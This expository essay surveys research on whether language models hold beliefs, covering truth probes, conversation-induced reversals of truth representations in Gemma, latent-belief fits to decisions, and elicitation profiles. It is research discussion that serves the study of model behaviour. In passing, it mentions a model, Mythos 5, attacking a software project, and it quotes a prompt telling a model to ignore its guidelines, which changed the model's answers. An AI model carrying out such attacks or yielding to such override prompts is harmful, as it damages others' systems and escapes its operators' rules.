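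On simple statements in their original wording, probes of Llama 3.1 8B had AUROCs of at least 0.96. The scores fell as the text became less familiar, measured by how badly the model predicted it. They fell to varying degrees in most of the ten models tested, and even on questions that the model answered correctly in a standard test. Translation also reduced the scores, although it didn't make the text less predictable.

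Haller and colleagues conclude that models' knowledge is shallow and depends on resemblance to the training text. The typos and punctuation changes are weaker evidence for this than the other changes, since a person would also find a garbled sentence harder to judge. Errors in the machine translations may account for some of the drop in French and Spanish. Ahmad and colleagues, using probes, found much more usable information in other languages. The scores show that true and false statements became harder to tell apart, but the model did not start marking the false ones as true. This looks more like the loss of access to facts in WikiProfile than like Lewis's two maps.

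Negation caused no such loss, even though Azaria and Mitchell's probes had failed on negated statements. When Haller and colleagues trained new probes on negated statements, the probes worked as well as before, so the earlier failure came from the probes and not from missing information. Whether probes trained only on plain statements also work on negated ones depends on the model. Bao and colleagues trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes did no better than chance on any topic in Llama 2 7B, but they beat chance on all six in the more capable Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. Beating chance is a low bar, but across the eight models tested, probes clearly tended to do better in more capable models.

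Poulis and colleagues found that results also depend on the layer probed. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" had an AUROC near 0 on negated sentences. It rated false negated sentences above true ones, as it would if it responded to whether the city and country matched and ignored the word "not". In the middle layers, the same kind of probe handled negation well. A researcher who looked only at layer 7 might have concluded that the model's beliefs were incoherent, when the model had not finished processing the sentence's meaning by that layer.

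Results also vary with the difficulty of the task. True and false statements about one city separate in the early layers, while sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" separate only in later ones. Poulis and colleagues also used statements that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five. One trained on lists of five reached 0.82, so the model's activations contained information that the first probe couldn't detect. No probe did well on sums with three operations. The models have 2 to 9 billion parameters and may be unable to do such sums without writing out the steps. The study didn't compare the probes with the models' answers.

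Putting "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement turned the truth direction almost at right angles to the direction for the bare statement. Different wordings of the instruction gave similar directions. These comparisons use the ordinary cosine, which can exaggerate such differences, but probes trained on bare statements also did much worse on the instructed versions at some layers. Reading a claim and evaluating it may therefore involve different representations. According to The Decoder's *AI models don't have a unified "self"*, Anthropic reports a similar division in Claude, which uses separate mechanisms for the fact that bananas are yellow and for confirming that the statement "Bananas are yellow" is true.

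### When a conversation reverses the representation

None of these experiments asks whether a model marks the same statement as true in one situation and false in another. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* does, using yes-or-no questions and Gemma 3 27B. The researchers recorded the model's activations as it processed each possible answer to a question, "Yes" or "No", and scored both with a probe. They summarized the results with a margin:

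margin = Σ [φ(*q*, *a*⁺) − φ(*q*, *a*⁻)]

The sum runs over the questions *q*. The factual answer is *a*⁺, the other answer is *a*⁻, and φ is the probe's score before its conversion to a probability. For example, if the question is "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" and the probe gives "No" a score of 2 and "Yes" a score of −3, the margin rises by 5. If the scores are swapped, it falls by 5. A negative margin means the non-factual answers now lie farther along the truth direction.

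The opposite-day game reversed both the margin and most of Gemma's answers. The probe might therefore have been tracking the appropriate answer, which is usually also the true one. To separate the two, the researchers trained new probes on both ordinary and opposite-day questions, with all answers labeled by the real facts. They used these more robust probes for the remaining experiments.

They then inserted existing conversations into Gemma's context, as though Gemma had taken part in them. In one, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The table shows how often Gemma then answered new questions correctly.

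| Questions | No conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General science facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Gemma's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | Not asked |
| Chakras | 77.8% | Not asked | 0% |

The internal representations followed the same pattern. The margin for general facts stayed roughly the same in both conversations, while the margin for questions on the conversation's topic became negative. Gemma 3 12B showed a similar but weaker effect, and the 4B version changed little.

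If Gemma was playing a role, that would explain why some answers flipped and others didn't. Someone playing a mystic has to give unusual answers about chakras but can still agree that sound doesn't travel through a vacuum. A role would also explain the drop on identity questions after the chakras conversation, because the character had claimed to be a god and some of these questions were about whether Gemma was a language model. The answers changed together, as we would expect if they came from one picture of the world.

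Another experiment makes it unlikely that Gemma had been persuaded. In a script where two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious, the margin swung back and forth as Gemma took each side in turn. The arguments for both sides stayed in the context throughout, so persuasion would not explain why the margin swung at every turn.

Stories had a much weaker effect than conversations. The margin hardly changed when the context contained a request for a science fiction story about a civilization inside the sun, followed by the story. A story about a language model called Gemma becoming conscious changed it somewhat more. In a conversation, the model has apparently made the earlier claims in its own voice, and the most natural continuation is for the same speaker to stand by them. A writer who has just finished a story, however, normally answers the next question as themselves.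 Andreas's account would suggest that Gemma's representations depend on which speaker it predicts will continue the text. If so, a story should matter less than a conversation even when its content is just as strange.

The researchers favor this role-play reading and doubt that the changes are changes of belief. They also added a message to the end of the chakras conversation, saying that the model had been undergoing evaluation and asking it to report any problems with its replies, followed by a reply that criticized them. This is close to asking the model to drop a role. The margin moved substantially toward the factual answers but still favored the non-factual ones. The model may not have fully left the role, or the conversation may have changed more than a role. The margin for general facts also got worse, which neither explanation predicts.

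A negative margin also doesn't establish that Gemma represented falsehoods about chakras as true. The probe may still have tracked which answer was appropriate in the role-played conversations, because training on opposite day covers only one of the many situations in which the appropriate answer differs from the true one. The researchers took the readings after the answer was already in the text, so they could not test whether the representation influenced it. In a separate experiment, they altered activations before the answer. A change that made Gemma more likely to answer yes without an earlier conversation made it more likely to answer no to questions about chakras after the chakras conversation. In the consciousness conversation, the same method had similar effects with and without the earlier text.

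### Whether probes can show belief without evidence from behavior

Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that probes can't show what kind of mental state they have found. A lawyer preparing a defense, for example, may take the client's innocence for granted without believing in it, which philosophers call acceptance. Like a belief, acceptance guides action and has to fit with other things the person takes for granted, so an internal state that played this role could meet all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions. The difference between belief and acceptance appears when circumstances change. A belief responds to evidence and should stay the same when only the practical stakes change, while the lawyer may drop the assumption on leaving the office.

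Friedman and Duede raise the same problem for fragmented belief, citing Elga and Rayo. If a subject uses different information in different situations, an investigator has to observe it in many of them, and Friedman and Duede find it hard to see how a probe could reveal this. They compare probing to studying a feather without ever having seen a bird fly. They think researchers should begin with what models do in varied conversations and tasks, and use that to decide what to look for inside the models.

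Herrmann and Levinstein had already given a reason to start with a model's internal states. Economists can measure people's confidence by offering them bets, but a language model can't collect its winnings and may not care about money. Its behavior consists almost entirely of text, but researchers can inspect and precisely alter its internal states.

The point about limited behavior is somewhat weaker now that models have begun to use tools and carry out long tasks. Mythos 5, for example, did more than produce statements when it attacked a software project. But as Bendaña and Mandelbaum admit, behavior may never show whether a mind has two stores of information or one store that it can only partly search.

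Friedman and Duede are right about probes trained and tested in a single setting, as most truth probes have been. But their doubt about fragmentation is too strong, because the work on Gemma shows that a probe can reveal dependence on context when researchers vary the context. Researchers could likewise separate belief from acceptance by raising the stakes of a question, keeping the evidence the same, and checking whether the probe's reading changes. They would still need to examine the model's behavior to interpret the result, as Herrmann and Levinstein's condition of use already requires.

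To test for fragmentation, the two kinds of evidence would work best in sequence. Researchers could first find a cue that reliably switches a model between two conflicting answers, then compare its activations for the same statement with and without the cue. Finally, they could transfer the difference in activations from one condition to the other and check whether the model's answers to related questions also change. Ahmad and colleagues did something like this with Arabic and English, but they were recovering information that the model had failed to use. Nobody has yet done it with two bodies of information that contradict each other.

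## Whether a single degree of belief can predict a model's answers and decisions

A doctor who thinks a patient has a 10% chance of kidney disease should report that figure when asked, might still order a cheap test, and should refuse an even-money bet that the patient is ill. One probability explains all three responses. If language models behave like this doctor, researchers don't need an access table with a separate probability for each request. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, by Alex Smolin and Bryan Wilder, provides the strongest evidence that the best models come close to behaving this way, at least when the prompt contains the relevant facts.

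### Fitting one belief to sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder used 500 cases in each of the three domains from their branching experiment: kidney disease, Werewolf and social science. Nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, answered the same 16 prompts about each case, three about likelihood and 13 about decisions. Twelve of the decisions came in matched sets of three, such as this one for kidney disease:

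- Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 33.3%.
- Accept or decline a bet that gains 2 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point if not.
- Decide whether to screen the patient, given that missing a case costs twice as much as screening a healthy person.

Anyone who wants the best average result should respond to all three prompts the same way. If the probability of disease is *z*, the bet is worth 2*z* − (1 − *z*) = 3*z* − 1 points on average, which is positive only when *z* is above 1/3. In the third prompt, the expected loss is 2*z* without screening and 1 − *z* with it, so screening is better when *z* is above 1/3. The other sets used thresholds of 20%, 10% and 5%.

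Smolin and Wilder then assumed that a single unobserved number, the latent belief *z*, lay behind all 16 of a model's answers about a case. For a yes-or-no decision, their equation is:

logit Pr(*a*ⱼ = 1 | *z*) = αⱼ + βⱼ × logit(*z*), where logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

Here *j* is the prompt, and *a*ⱼ = 1 means the model takes the action, such as screening the patient. Pr(*a*ⱼ = 1 | *z*) is the probability that it does so when its latent belief is *z*. The logit function converts a probability into log odds, so 50% becomes 0 and αⱼ is the log odds of acting when *z* is 50%. The number βⱼ, which is always positive, measures how sharply the decision depends on the belief.

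The model is equally likely to act or not when logit(*z*) = −αⱼ/βⱼ, and this value of *z* is its effective threshold. For example, if α is 2.08 and β is 3, the threshold is 33.3%, and the model acts 11% of the time when *z* is 20% and 89% of the time when *z* is 50%. With a larger β and the same threshold, the model would switch more abruptly from not acting to acting as *z* rises. A separate equation treats the model's stated probabilities as scattered around *z*, which keeps the latent belief on a probability scale.

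The experimenters estimated α, β and the other settings from about four-fifths of the cases. For each remaining case, they inferred *z* from the three answers about likelihood and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They then inferred *z* from the decisions and used it to predict the answers.

### How well the latent belief predicted behavior

For the most capable models, the predictions had a concordance of 0.8 to 0.95. Concordance extends AUROC to answers with more than two possible values, and random guessing scores 0.5 on both. The predictions also explained 60% to 90% of the variation in these models' answers. Less capable models were much harder to predict.

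In a stricter test, Smolin and Wilder removed the separate α and β for each prompt and used the threshold that the instructions implied. They fitted this version to two of the three kinds of instruction (thresholds, bets and costs) and predicted decisions under the third. They also fitted it to two domains and predicted the third, then changed both the kind of instruction and the domain at once. The strongest models remained highly predictable, with AUROCs close to 1. Knowing only a model's habits in medical screening would give no reason to expect particular votes in Werewolf, so attributing a degree of belief to the model helps somewhat in predicting its decisions.

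They also tried giving each case two latent numbers instead of one. If a model used one estimate of a patient's risk when stating a probability and an unrelated one when betting, the second number should have improved the predictions, but it made almost no difference. This comparison would still miss a gap between the two estimates that was the same in every case. For example, a model that raised its odds of disease by half whenever it had to bet would look exactly like a model with a lower threshold for betting.

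The inferred thresholds help with this problem. GPT-5.6 Terra's were close to those in its instructions, regardless of how the prompt described the decision. Weaker models had different thresholds for equivalent decisions, and often required a higher probability to accept a bet than to take the same action described differently. These framing effects might come from a lower degree of belief when betting or from a dislike of risk, and the thresholds alone don't distinguish the two. Either way, the weaker models' answers varied systematically with a latent belief, even though the models did not reliably convert it into numbers and decisions.

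For the best models, one stated probability carried over 90% of the predictive information in the latent belief. Smolin and Wilder calculated this share by comparing how far each set of predictions exceeded a concordance of 0.5. For example, if all the other answers gave a concordance of 0.90 and the stated probability alone gave 0.87, the share would be 0.37/0.40, or about 93%. In tasks like these, researchers can therefore learn most of a strong model's latent belief by asking it for a probability.

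Every prompt told the model to reason before answering, so it could have estimated the probability anew each time and then applied the rule. The results therefore don't show that it had an estimate of the patient's risk before anyone asked. In the branching experiment, the estimate also depended partly on the reasoning an instance had already written. An interpretationist can accept a belief formed this way, while a representationalist would want evidence from inside the network.

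### Stated probabilities that leave information out

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study that Wilder also worked on, had less favorable results. It tested GPT-5 with minimal and with extensive thinking, DeepSeek R1, and Llama 4 Scout. The models assessed patients for heart disease and diabetes, and children with fever or persistent crying. A model stated the probability of a condition in one session, and in another it diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or declined to decide.

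If a model's stated probability that a patient is ill contains all the information it uses to decide on a diagnosis, then among patients given the same probability, those it diagnoses as ill should be just as likely to be ill as the others. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% probability of illness but diagnoses only 50 of them as ill. If 45% of those 50 turn out to be ill, compared with 15% of the others, its decisions must have used information that the stated probability left out.

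All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test. But for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, taking the decision into account reduced the error in predicting patients' conditions by only about 5% to 6% on average. For Llama, the reduction was 15%.

Yamin and colleagues say an agent that fails the test must "know more than they say". Another, less interesting explanation is that each session makes its own rough estimate, so the decision adds a second estimate of the same patient's risk. This helps for the same reason that people's second guesses about the world's airports do. Smolin and Wilder's results fit this explanation. When they inferred the belief from all 16 answers instead of using one stated number, strong models' decisions contained little further information about the outcome, though these models were also newer.

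The stated probabilities did guide decisions in the right direction. As the stated risk rises, a model's choices should shift toward those better suited to a patient who is ill. They clearly did in 9 of the 16 combinations. The results in six more were compatible with choices that sometimes stayed the same as the risk rose, and only Llama's decisions about fever clearly moved the wrong way at some point.

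### Bets and other actions that contradict stated confidence

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, found larger gaps between what models say and what they do. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, about future events from the forecasting site Metaculus. They measured the models' confidence, then gave them the market's odds and an imaginary sum of money to bet. Each model bet on the side its own confidence favored at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models bet against their own confidence in most cases.

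Noise can't easily explain this result, because the models bet consistently. When the researchers changed the goal from maximizing money to maximizing its logarithm, which rewards caution, the directions of each model's bets had a correlation of around 90% with those it had made before. But the bets didn't match the confidence the models had expressed elsewhere. We would expect this if different information guided the models when they bet and when they expressed confidence.

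The betting prompt also included the market's odds, but this evidence alone shouldn't reverse a bet. A model that thinks an event is 80% likely and learns that the market's odds imply 60% might settle on 70%, and it should then still bet on the event.

Another possible explanation is that models misunderstood what makes a bet worthwhile. If a model gives an event a 60% chance and the market gives it 80%, the model should bet against it. A model that always bets on the more likely outcome will choose the wrong side, even if its belief hasn't changed. Pal and colleagues first tested the models with bets on a fair coin, and all but Gemma 2 9B consistently chose the right side. But neither side of a fair coin is more likely to come up, so this test would not have revealed the mistake.

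The two studies also use different standards. A model that gives an event a probability of 60% but refuses a bet on it at 2 to 1 has acted against its stated confidence. But if it reliably takes such bets only at a probability of 70% or more, Smolin and Wilder can still predict its decisions from a single latent belief. Their models were also newer and were given the facts of each case in the prompt, whereas Pal and colleagues' models had to forecast real events.

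In another experiment, Pal and colleagues gave models trivia questions and a search tool to use when unsure. The models generally searched more often when their confidence was low, but the relationship was only moderate, and for some models and measures of confidence it was close to zero. Pal and colleagues say such gaps may arise because their methods don't measure the confidence that guides a model's actions, or because the model has no fixed confidence to measure. They think both probably contribute.

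Later work suggests that some models act too readily. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), models kept answering when heavy penalties for errors made abstaining the better choice, even though their stated confidence was accurate enough to show which questions to skip. Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, asked 12 frontier models about market movements that nobody could predict. The models committed to a direction 6.5% of the time when they saw only the question and 54.0% when they also saw the most extensive set of professional-looking data. In a related comparison, displaying invented figures raised the rate from 24.5% to 36.8%, about as much as real data did.

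Aggarwal concludes that the models fail at deciding whether to act. If so, they could have one belief about the market and a strong habit of giving an answer, rather than two conflicting beliefs. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), by contrast, models chose what to test over many steps, and their stated beliefs agreed well with their choices, although they overreacted to new data.

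### Probabilities that do not fit together

The probabilities a model states should also be consistent with one another. If it gives smokers a 30% chance of an illness and non-smokers a 10% chance, and estimates that half of a group smokes, it should give a random member of the group a 20% chance. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) found that models often broke such rules in ways that resembled human errors.

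Yamin and colleagues tested the rule by asking models for the overall probability and each of its parts. The models' answers typically conflicted much more than those of a statistical model trained on the true probabilities. Models that did well on the tests of decisions didn't always do well on this one, so a model's stated probability can predict its choices well even when it is inconsistent with the other probabilities the model states.

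*Partition, Prompt, Aggregate* also reports widespread failures of this rule, and finds that combining a model's estimates for small groups is more accurate than asking about the whole population. Questions about smokers and non-smokers may help a model retrieve information that it doesn't use when asked about everyone, which would be a difference between rows of an access table. But averaging alone could also explain the gain.

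Similar problems arise when a model receives new evidence. Suppose a model gives a patient a 10% chance of disease, or odds of 1 to 9, and considers a test result 4.5 times as likely if the patient is ill than if the patient is healthy. By Bayes' theorem, the odds become 4.5 to 9, a probability of 33%. Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, measure how far models depart from such calculations. With some methods of taking in evidence, models made nearly Bayesian updates, while with others they seemed to rely on a learned rule of thumb.

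The rules of thumb often led to better results than exact Bayesian calculation. Chen and colleagues infer that the models' probabilities are inaccurate, so calculating correctly from them doesn't help. An incoherent answer may therefore contain information that the model's other probabilities lack. This result is evidence against the model having a single coherent assignment of probabilities, but it doesn't show that the model has two stable bodies of information or when each would guide it.

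Coherence seems to improve with capability. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* found that larger and more capable base models updated their probabilities more consistently with the theorem. This agrees with Smolin and Wilder's finding that stronger models are easier to describe with a single latent belief.

### Errors on easy questions

Even strong models are less reliable than their average scores suggest. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families, each with an original and three variants that require the same skill. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The researchers estimated that these models would answer all four questions in a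 family correctly four times each 85.8% of the time, on average.

A drop of this kind is expected, since the stricter measure requires all 16 answers to be correct. A model with an independent 97% chance of success on each attempt would pass only 0.97¹⁶ = 61% of the families. The real models did much better, so their errors must be concentrated in certain families. Even in those families, the top models were almost certain to get at least one of the 16 answers right, so they are capable of solving them.

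This is weak evidence about belief, however. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across all the models, and a model that miscounts mugs doesn't necessarily have conflicting beliefs about them. The variants can have different right answers, so a model that fails only one of them hasn't contradicted itself. Kelly and colleagues selected questions that some model had already got wrong, so errors are more common than on easy questions in general. The result mainly shows that an average accuracy of 97% is compatible with repeated failures on particular questions. A researcher who asked each version only once could mistake those failures for an effect of wording.

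### Whether next-word prediction rules out coherence

Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that some incoherence is unavoidable because of how language models choose words. Suppose A and B can't both be true, and a model's probabilities for answering "yes" are 0.4 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.8 for "A or B". These probabilities are coherent. But if the software always picks the likelier answer, the model denies both A and B but affirms "A or B". If the software samples the answers in separate sessions, the three answers contradict one another about 54% of the time.

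Asking a model for probabilities doesn't solve the problem, because it then has to choose among sentences that each state a probability. In the invented example below, a model is unsure which of three forecasts is right.

| Forecast | Weight | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.4 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Second | 0.3 | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Third | 0.3 | 30% | 20% | 50% |
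| Most likely answer | | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| Average answer | | 19% | 23% | 42% |

The most likely answers do not add up, even though each forecast does. Someone could sell this model a bet that pays $1 if A or B happens for 50 cents, and buy separate $1 bets on A and B from it for 10 and 20 cents. The payouts cancel, so the model loses 20 cents whatever happens. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

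Goldstein makes a parallel argument about choices. A model could be two-thirds confident that A is better than B, that B is better than C, and that C is better than A. If it always picks the likelier answer, its choices will form a cycle, like the majority's view of the three tennis players' heights. A trader could then use the model as a money pump, repeatedly leading it around the cycle and charging a small fee for each exchange.

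In the table, however, the average answers do add up. The incoherence comes from selecting a single answer, so a researcher could still recover coherent probabilities by averaging many sampled answers. A latent belief inferred from many outputs can likewise be more coherent than the outputs themselves. Goldstein's argument is therefore compatible with Smolin and Wilder's results, though it shows why a single answer may misrepresent the belief they infer.

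The argument also makes two assumptions about ideal models. The first is that the probability of each answer reflects how likely the answer is to be true, consistently across different questions. The second is that the model remains uncertain about claims about likelihoods and preferences. Post-training could break the first assumption by rewarding a model for accurate forecasts, so that it assigns a high probability to "19%" in the example above even though none of the three forecasts contains that figure. Goldstein replies that avoiding his result may require making the probabilities over words significantly less accurate. That would be a serious problem for a system meant to predict text, but less so for an assistant meant to give good forecasts.

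Goldstein accepts that the problem may disappear within a single conversation, where the model can take its earlier answers into account. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) supports this distinction. Probabilities from different conversations often broke basic rules, such as that the probabilities of all possible outcomes must add up to 1, while stronger models were mostly coherent within one conversation. On Goldstein's view, we may then be able to treat the model as an agent that lasts only as long as the conversation.

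This would threaten the idea that the weights have beliefs only if belief requires more coherence than models achieve across conversations. In *do llms have beliefs*, Wilder proposes the practical standard that attributing beliefs to a system is useful if its behavior is coherent enough for an observer to infer what it will try to do next. People often meet this standard without meeting Goldstein's ideal, and the strongest models met it in Smolin and Wilder's decision problems.

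### Whether a model ought to be coherent

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Are Language Models Rational?* that a base model is not subject to norms of coherence, even if it represents the world. Its task is to predict text that contradicts itself, so a false or inconsistent representation that improved its predictions would be doing what it was supposed to do. They distinguish between failing to meet a standard and not being subject to it, using the example of a toaster. No standard of rationality applies to a toaster, so it isn't irrational.

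Belief, unlike imagination, aims at truth. If you aren't the head chef of a French restaurant, it isn't a mistake to imagine that you are, but it is a mistake to believe it. Hofweber and colleagues think post-training can give a model's internal states this aim by rewarding truthful answers. Contradictory states then become faults, because they can't all be true. Hofweber and colleagues admit that human raters may reward answers that seem true to them instead of answers that are true, which makes the link between reward and truth less direct.

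On this view, a contradiction in a base model's output doesn't show that its beliefs are fragmented, since it may have no beliefs. The same contradiction in an assistant is better evidence of fragmented beliefs. But whether a model ought to be coherent doesn't determine how coherent it is. Even base models follow Bayes' theorem more closely as they get larger, although Hofweber and colleagues would not fault them for departing from it.

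They also propose a way to read a model's degree of belief, or credence, in a proposition *p* from its probabilities for the next words:

cr(*p*) = as(*p*) / (as(*p*) + ds(*p*))

Here as(*p*) is the probability that the model assents when asked whether *p* is the case, with an answer such as "yes" or "sure", and ds(*p*) is the probability that it dissents. If a model has a 60% chance of assenting, a 20% chance of dissenting and a 20% chance of avoiding the question, its credence is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 75%. Hofweber and colleagues note that the formula won't work for a model that lies. The formula also measures the response to one question in one context, so a model with fragmented beliefs would have a different credence in each row of its access table.

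Goldstein objects that such probabilities don't play the role of beliefs, because beliefs combine with desires to produce actions, while a language model selects words by their probability alone. But in Smolin and Wilder's matched decisions, when the instructions changed how much a missed case mattered, GPT-5.6 Terra's threshold for screening changed roughly as it would for someone who combined a belief about the patient with the goal of avoiding missed cases. For an interpretationist, this pattern of behavior is enough to attribute a belief. Goldstein could still deny that the network produces its decisions by combining a belief with a desire.

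### Conditions that the latent-belief experiment left out

All 16 prompts about a patient contained the same profile, so every row of the access table started with the same facts. The experiment tested whether the model used those facts in the same way for different requests. Fragmented belief is most likely to appear when the available information differs between conditions, as it does for direct and reverse questions about Oasis.

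The prompts also left out most of the other conditions that changed models' answers in earlier experiments. No user insisted on a wrong diagnosis, and the language stayed the same. Each decision was a single choice, unlike Mythos 5's long hacking task. A single latent belief worked in these decision problems, but the results don't show whether one would also work under those conditions.

Researchers could test this with the same method by presenting each patient's profile in English and Korean, with and without a user who pushes for a particular diagnosis, and fitting one latent belief to all the answers. If adding a second latent number still made no difference, and the thresholds stayed the same across conditions, a single belief would explain the model's behavior more simply than several fragments. If fitting the Korean answers required a separate number, researchers would have to check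 whether the model had misunderstood the Korean text before concluding that its beliefs varied with language.

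## How to elicit beliefs that depend on context

A language model can give opposite answers about itself depending on how someone asks, and each answer can be fairly stable. In *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026), a model denied being conscious 23 times out of 25 when asked directly. When the prompt told it to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, it claimed to be conscious 19 times out of 25. When asked to write a diary entry as itself, it described a human life 24 times out of 25, with walks by a river and birdsong in the morning.

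A researcher who used only the first or the second prompt would have reported a firm belief, and the choice of prompt would have determined which one. The paper argues that if human diaries in the training text explain the diary entry, transcripts of AI assistants explain the denial equally well. This is a reason not to treat the denial as the model's real view and the other answers as play-acting.

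Small details of format matter too. *Replication Without Persistence in Hosted LLMs* (2026), which elicited models' probabilities about an opponent's pieces in a game, calls the format "a scientific choice rather than an implementation detail". The paper rejected a format that identified each probability only by its position in a list, because a response that depends on an irrelevant order doesn't measure belief. It used a format that attached each probability to a named candidate instead.

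A single answer is evidence about one row of a model's access table, which lists the information available to the model in each context. To report that a belief depends on context, researchers need evidence from several rows and a reason for choosing those rows.

### A procedure for building a profile

A profile lists how often a model gives each answer to one question under several elicitation conditions. A researcher can build one in seven steps.

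1. Fix the proposition. Write down what would make it true, and avoid questions with several right answers. Even a correct translation can change the question. Mizumoto, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-linguistic disagreement as a conflict of semantic alignment norms in multilingual AI*, cite a survey about someone who has studied skiing from books and videos but never skied. Of the Japanese speakers, 68% judged that this person knows how to ski, compared with 19% of the English speakers.
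2. Choose conditions that match the intended use. Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, warn that question-answering gives only "a narrow window" into a model's beliefs. *Pander Score* (2026) uses 32 realistic requests per proposition, none of which mentions that anyone is measuring beliefs. Each request should draw noticeably different replies from a model that gives the proposition a 5% chance and one that gives it 30%.
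3. Repeat each prompt exactly, to find the noise floor. Yamin and colleagues asked models for patients' risks, then changed the prompt to explain how they would score errors. Llama's answers to the original prompt had a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points, and its answers to the new one typically differed from them by 22. For GPT-5 with minimal thinking, both figures were about 11, so there is no clear sign that the new prompt mattered.
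4. Vary one feature at a time. Researchers often compare a claim in the system message with the same claim from a user. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) points out that this usually also moves the claim from before the question to after the answer options. Features can also interact, so it helps to test them in combination. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) crossed three two-way features, which gives eight conditions. For incidental wording, it is enough to pick templates at random, as Manev did.
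5. Test recognition as well as recall, by offering the right answer among alternatives. The alternatives should include the model's own earlier wrong answers.
6. Run the conditions with and without thinking.
7. Report the whole profile before any average.

### A factual and a moral profile

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model believes that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk, and asks it 100 times in each condition. The numbers in this example and the next are invented.

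| Elicitation condition | The Boardwalk | Most common wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| English, no thinking | 92% | 3% |
| English, thinking | 96% | 2% |
| Korean, no thinking | 30% | 12% |
| Korean, thinking | 84% | 5% |
| Korean, four options, no thinking | 88% | 6% |
| English, no thinking, after a user insists on another club | 24% | 74% |

The Boardwalk average of 69% is far from the figure in every row. The difference between the first two rows is small enough to be noise. In Korean without thinking, the model usually gets the club wrong, but no single wrong answer dominates, and two answers to the same prompt would disagree more than 80% of the time. Its accuracy recovers when it thinks or sees the options. This looks like a failure of recall rather than a second belief about Oasis.

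The last row is different because the model settles on one wrong answer. The profile alone doesn't show whether the model believes the user or is only agreeing without believing. To find out, the researcher would have to start new conversations and add back parts of the original conversation, one at a time.

The moral question is about a user who promised to help a friend move house but canceled on the morning of the move to study for an exam. The proposition is that the user was at fault. This question has no correct option for the model to recognize, so the researcher instead asks about the negated proposition, that the user was not at fault.

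| Elicitation condition | Answers that blame the user |
|---|---|
| "Was I at fault?", verdict before explanation | 85% |
| The same story in the third person, verdict before explanation | 80% |
| "Was I at fault?", explanation before verdict | 45% |
| "Was I at fault?", thinking, then verdict | 50% |
| "Is it true that I was not at fault?", verdict before explanation | 40% |

The model answers yes to "Was I at fault?" 85% of the time, but it also answers yes to the negated question 60% of the time. If it judged both by one standard, those figures would add up to about 100%, not 145%, so part of the firm opinion suggested by the first question comes from a habit of saying yes. When the model gives its reasons before answering, it is close to evenly split, so it is fair to report that it has no settled view of this case.

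Real models' answers can differ even more between a claim and its negation. In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026), open models endorsed an action in a moral dilemma 24% of the time when the prompt used "should" and 77% of the time when it used "should not". The automatic scoring overstates how often models endorsed the action. The rise was much smaller for US commercial models, from 25% to 34%.

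### What each summary of a profile assumes

People who use a model often need one answer rather than a table. There are several ways to get one, and each assumes something about how unified the model's beliefs are.

| Summary | Assumption |
|---|---|
| The majority answer | There is one belief, and errors cancel out across conditions |
| The answer after thinking | Thinking brings together information that quick answers leave out |
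| A fitted latent belief | One number lies behind all the answers, though some reflect it better than others |
| The view the model endorses after seeing its conflicting answers | The model can combine its fragments, and the combined view is more authoritative than the others |

The majority answer depends on which conditions the researcher includes. In the Oasis profile, the Boardwalk is the majority answer by a wide margin. If the researcher added seven more wordings of the user's insistence and got the same results, the majority answer would be the wrong club.

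Even within a single condition, the most common answer may not show everything a model can produce. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) sampled 16 responses to each of 150 questions from three models. The majority answer was right 78.4% of the time, but at least one response was right 87.7% of the time. When the majority answer was wrong, the right answer still appeared in 43% of cases. A rare right answer may be a lucky guess, so it is only weak evidence that the model believed it.

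When the problem is recall, as in the Korean rows, the model's answer after thinking is a sensible summary of its belief. That answer is less suitable for the moral question, where thinking may produce a view the model didn't have before. In both cases, thinking is one more elicitation condition and may introduce false statements.

Fitting a single number for the latent belief at least allows some conditions to be less informative than others. One such number predicted decisions well for the strongest models in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. But this doesn't work for a single question about Oasis, because estimating how each condition relates to the belief takes many cases. One number may also fit poorly, and if a second clearly improves the predictions, the researcher should report two.

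### Showing a model its own contradictions

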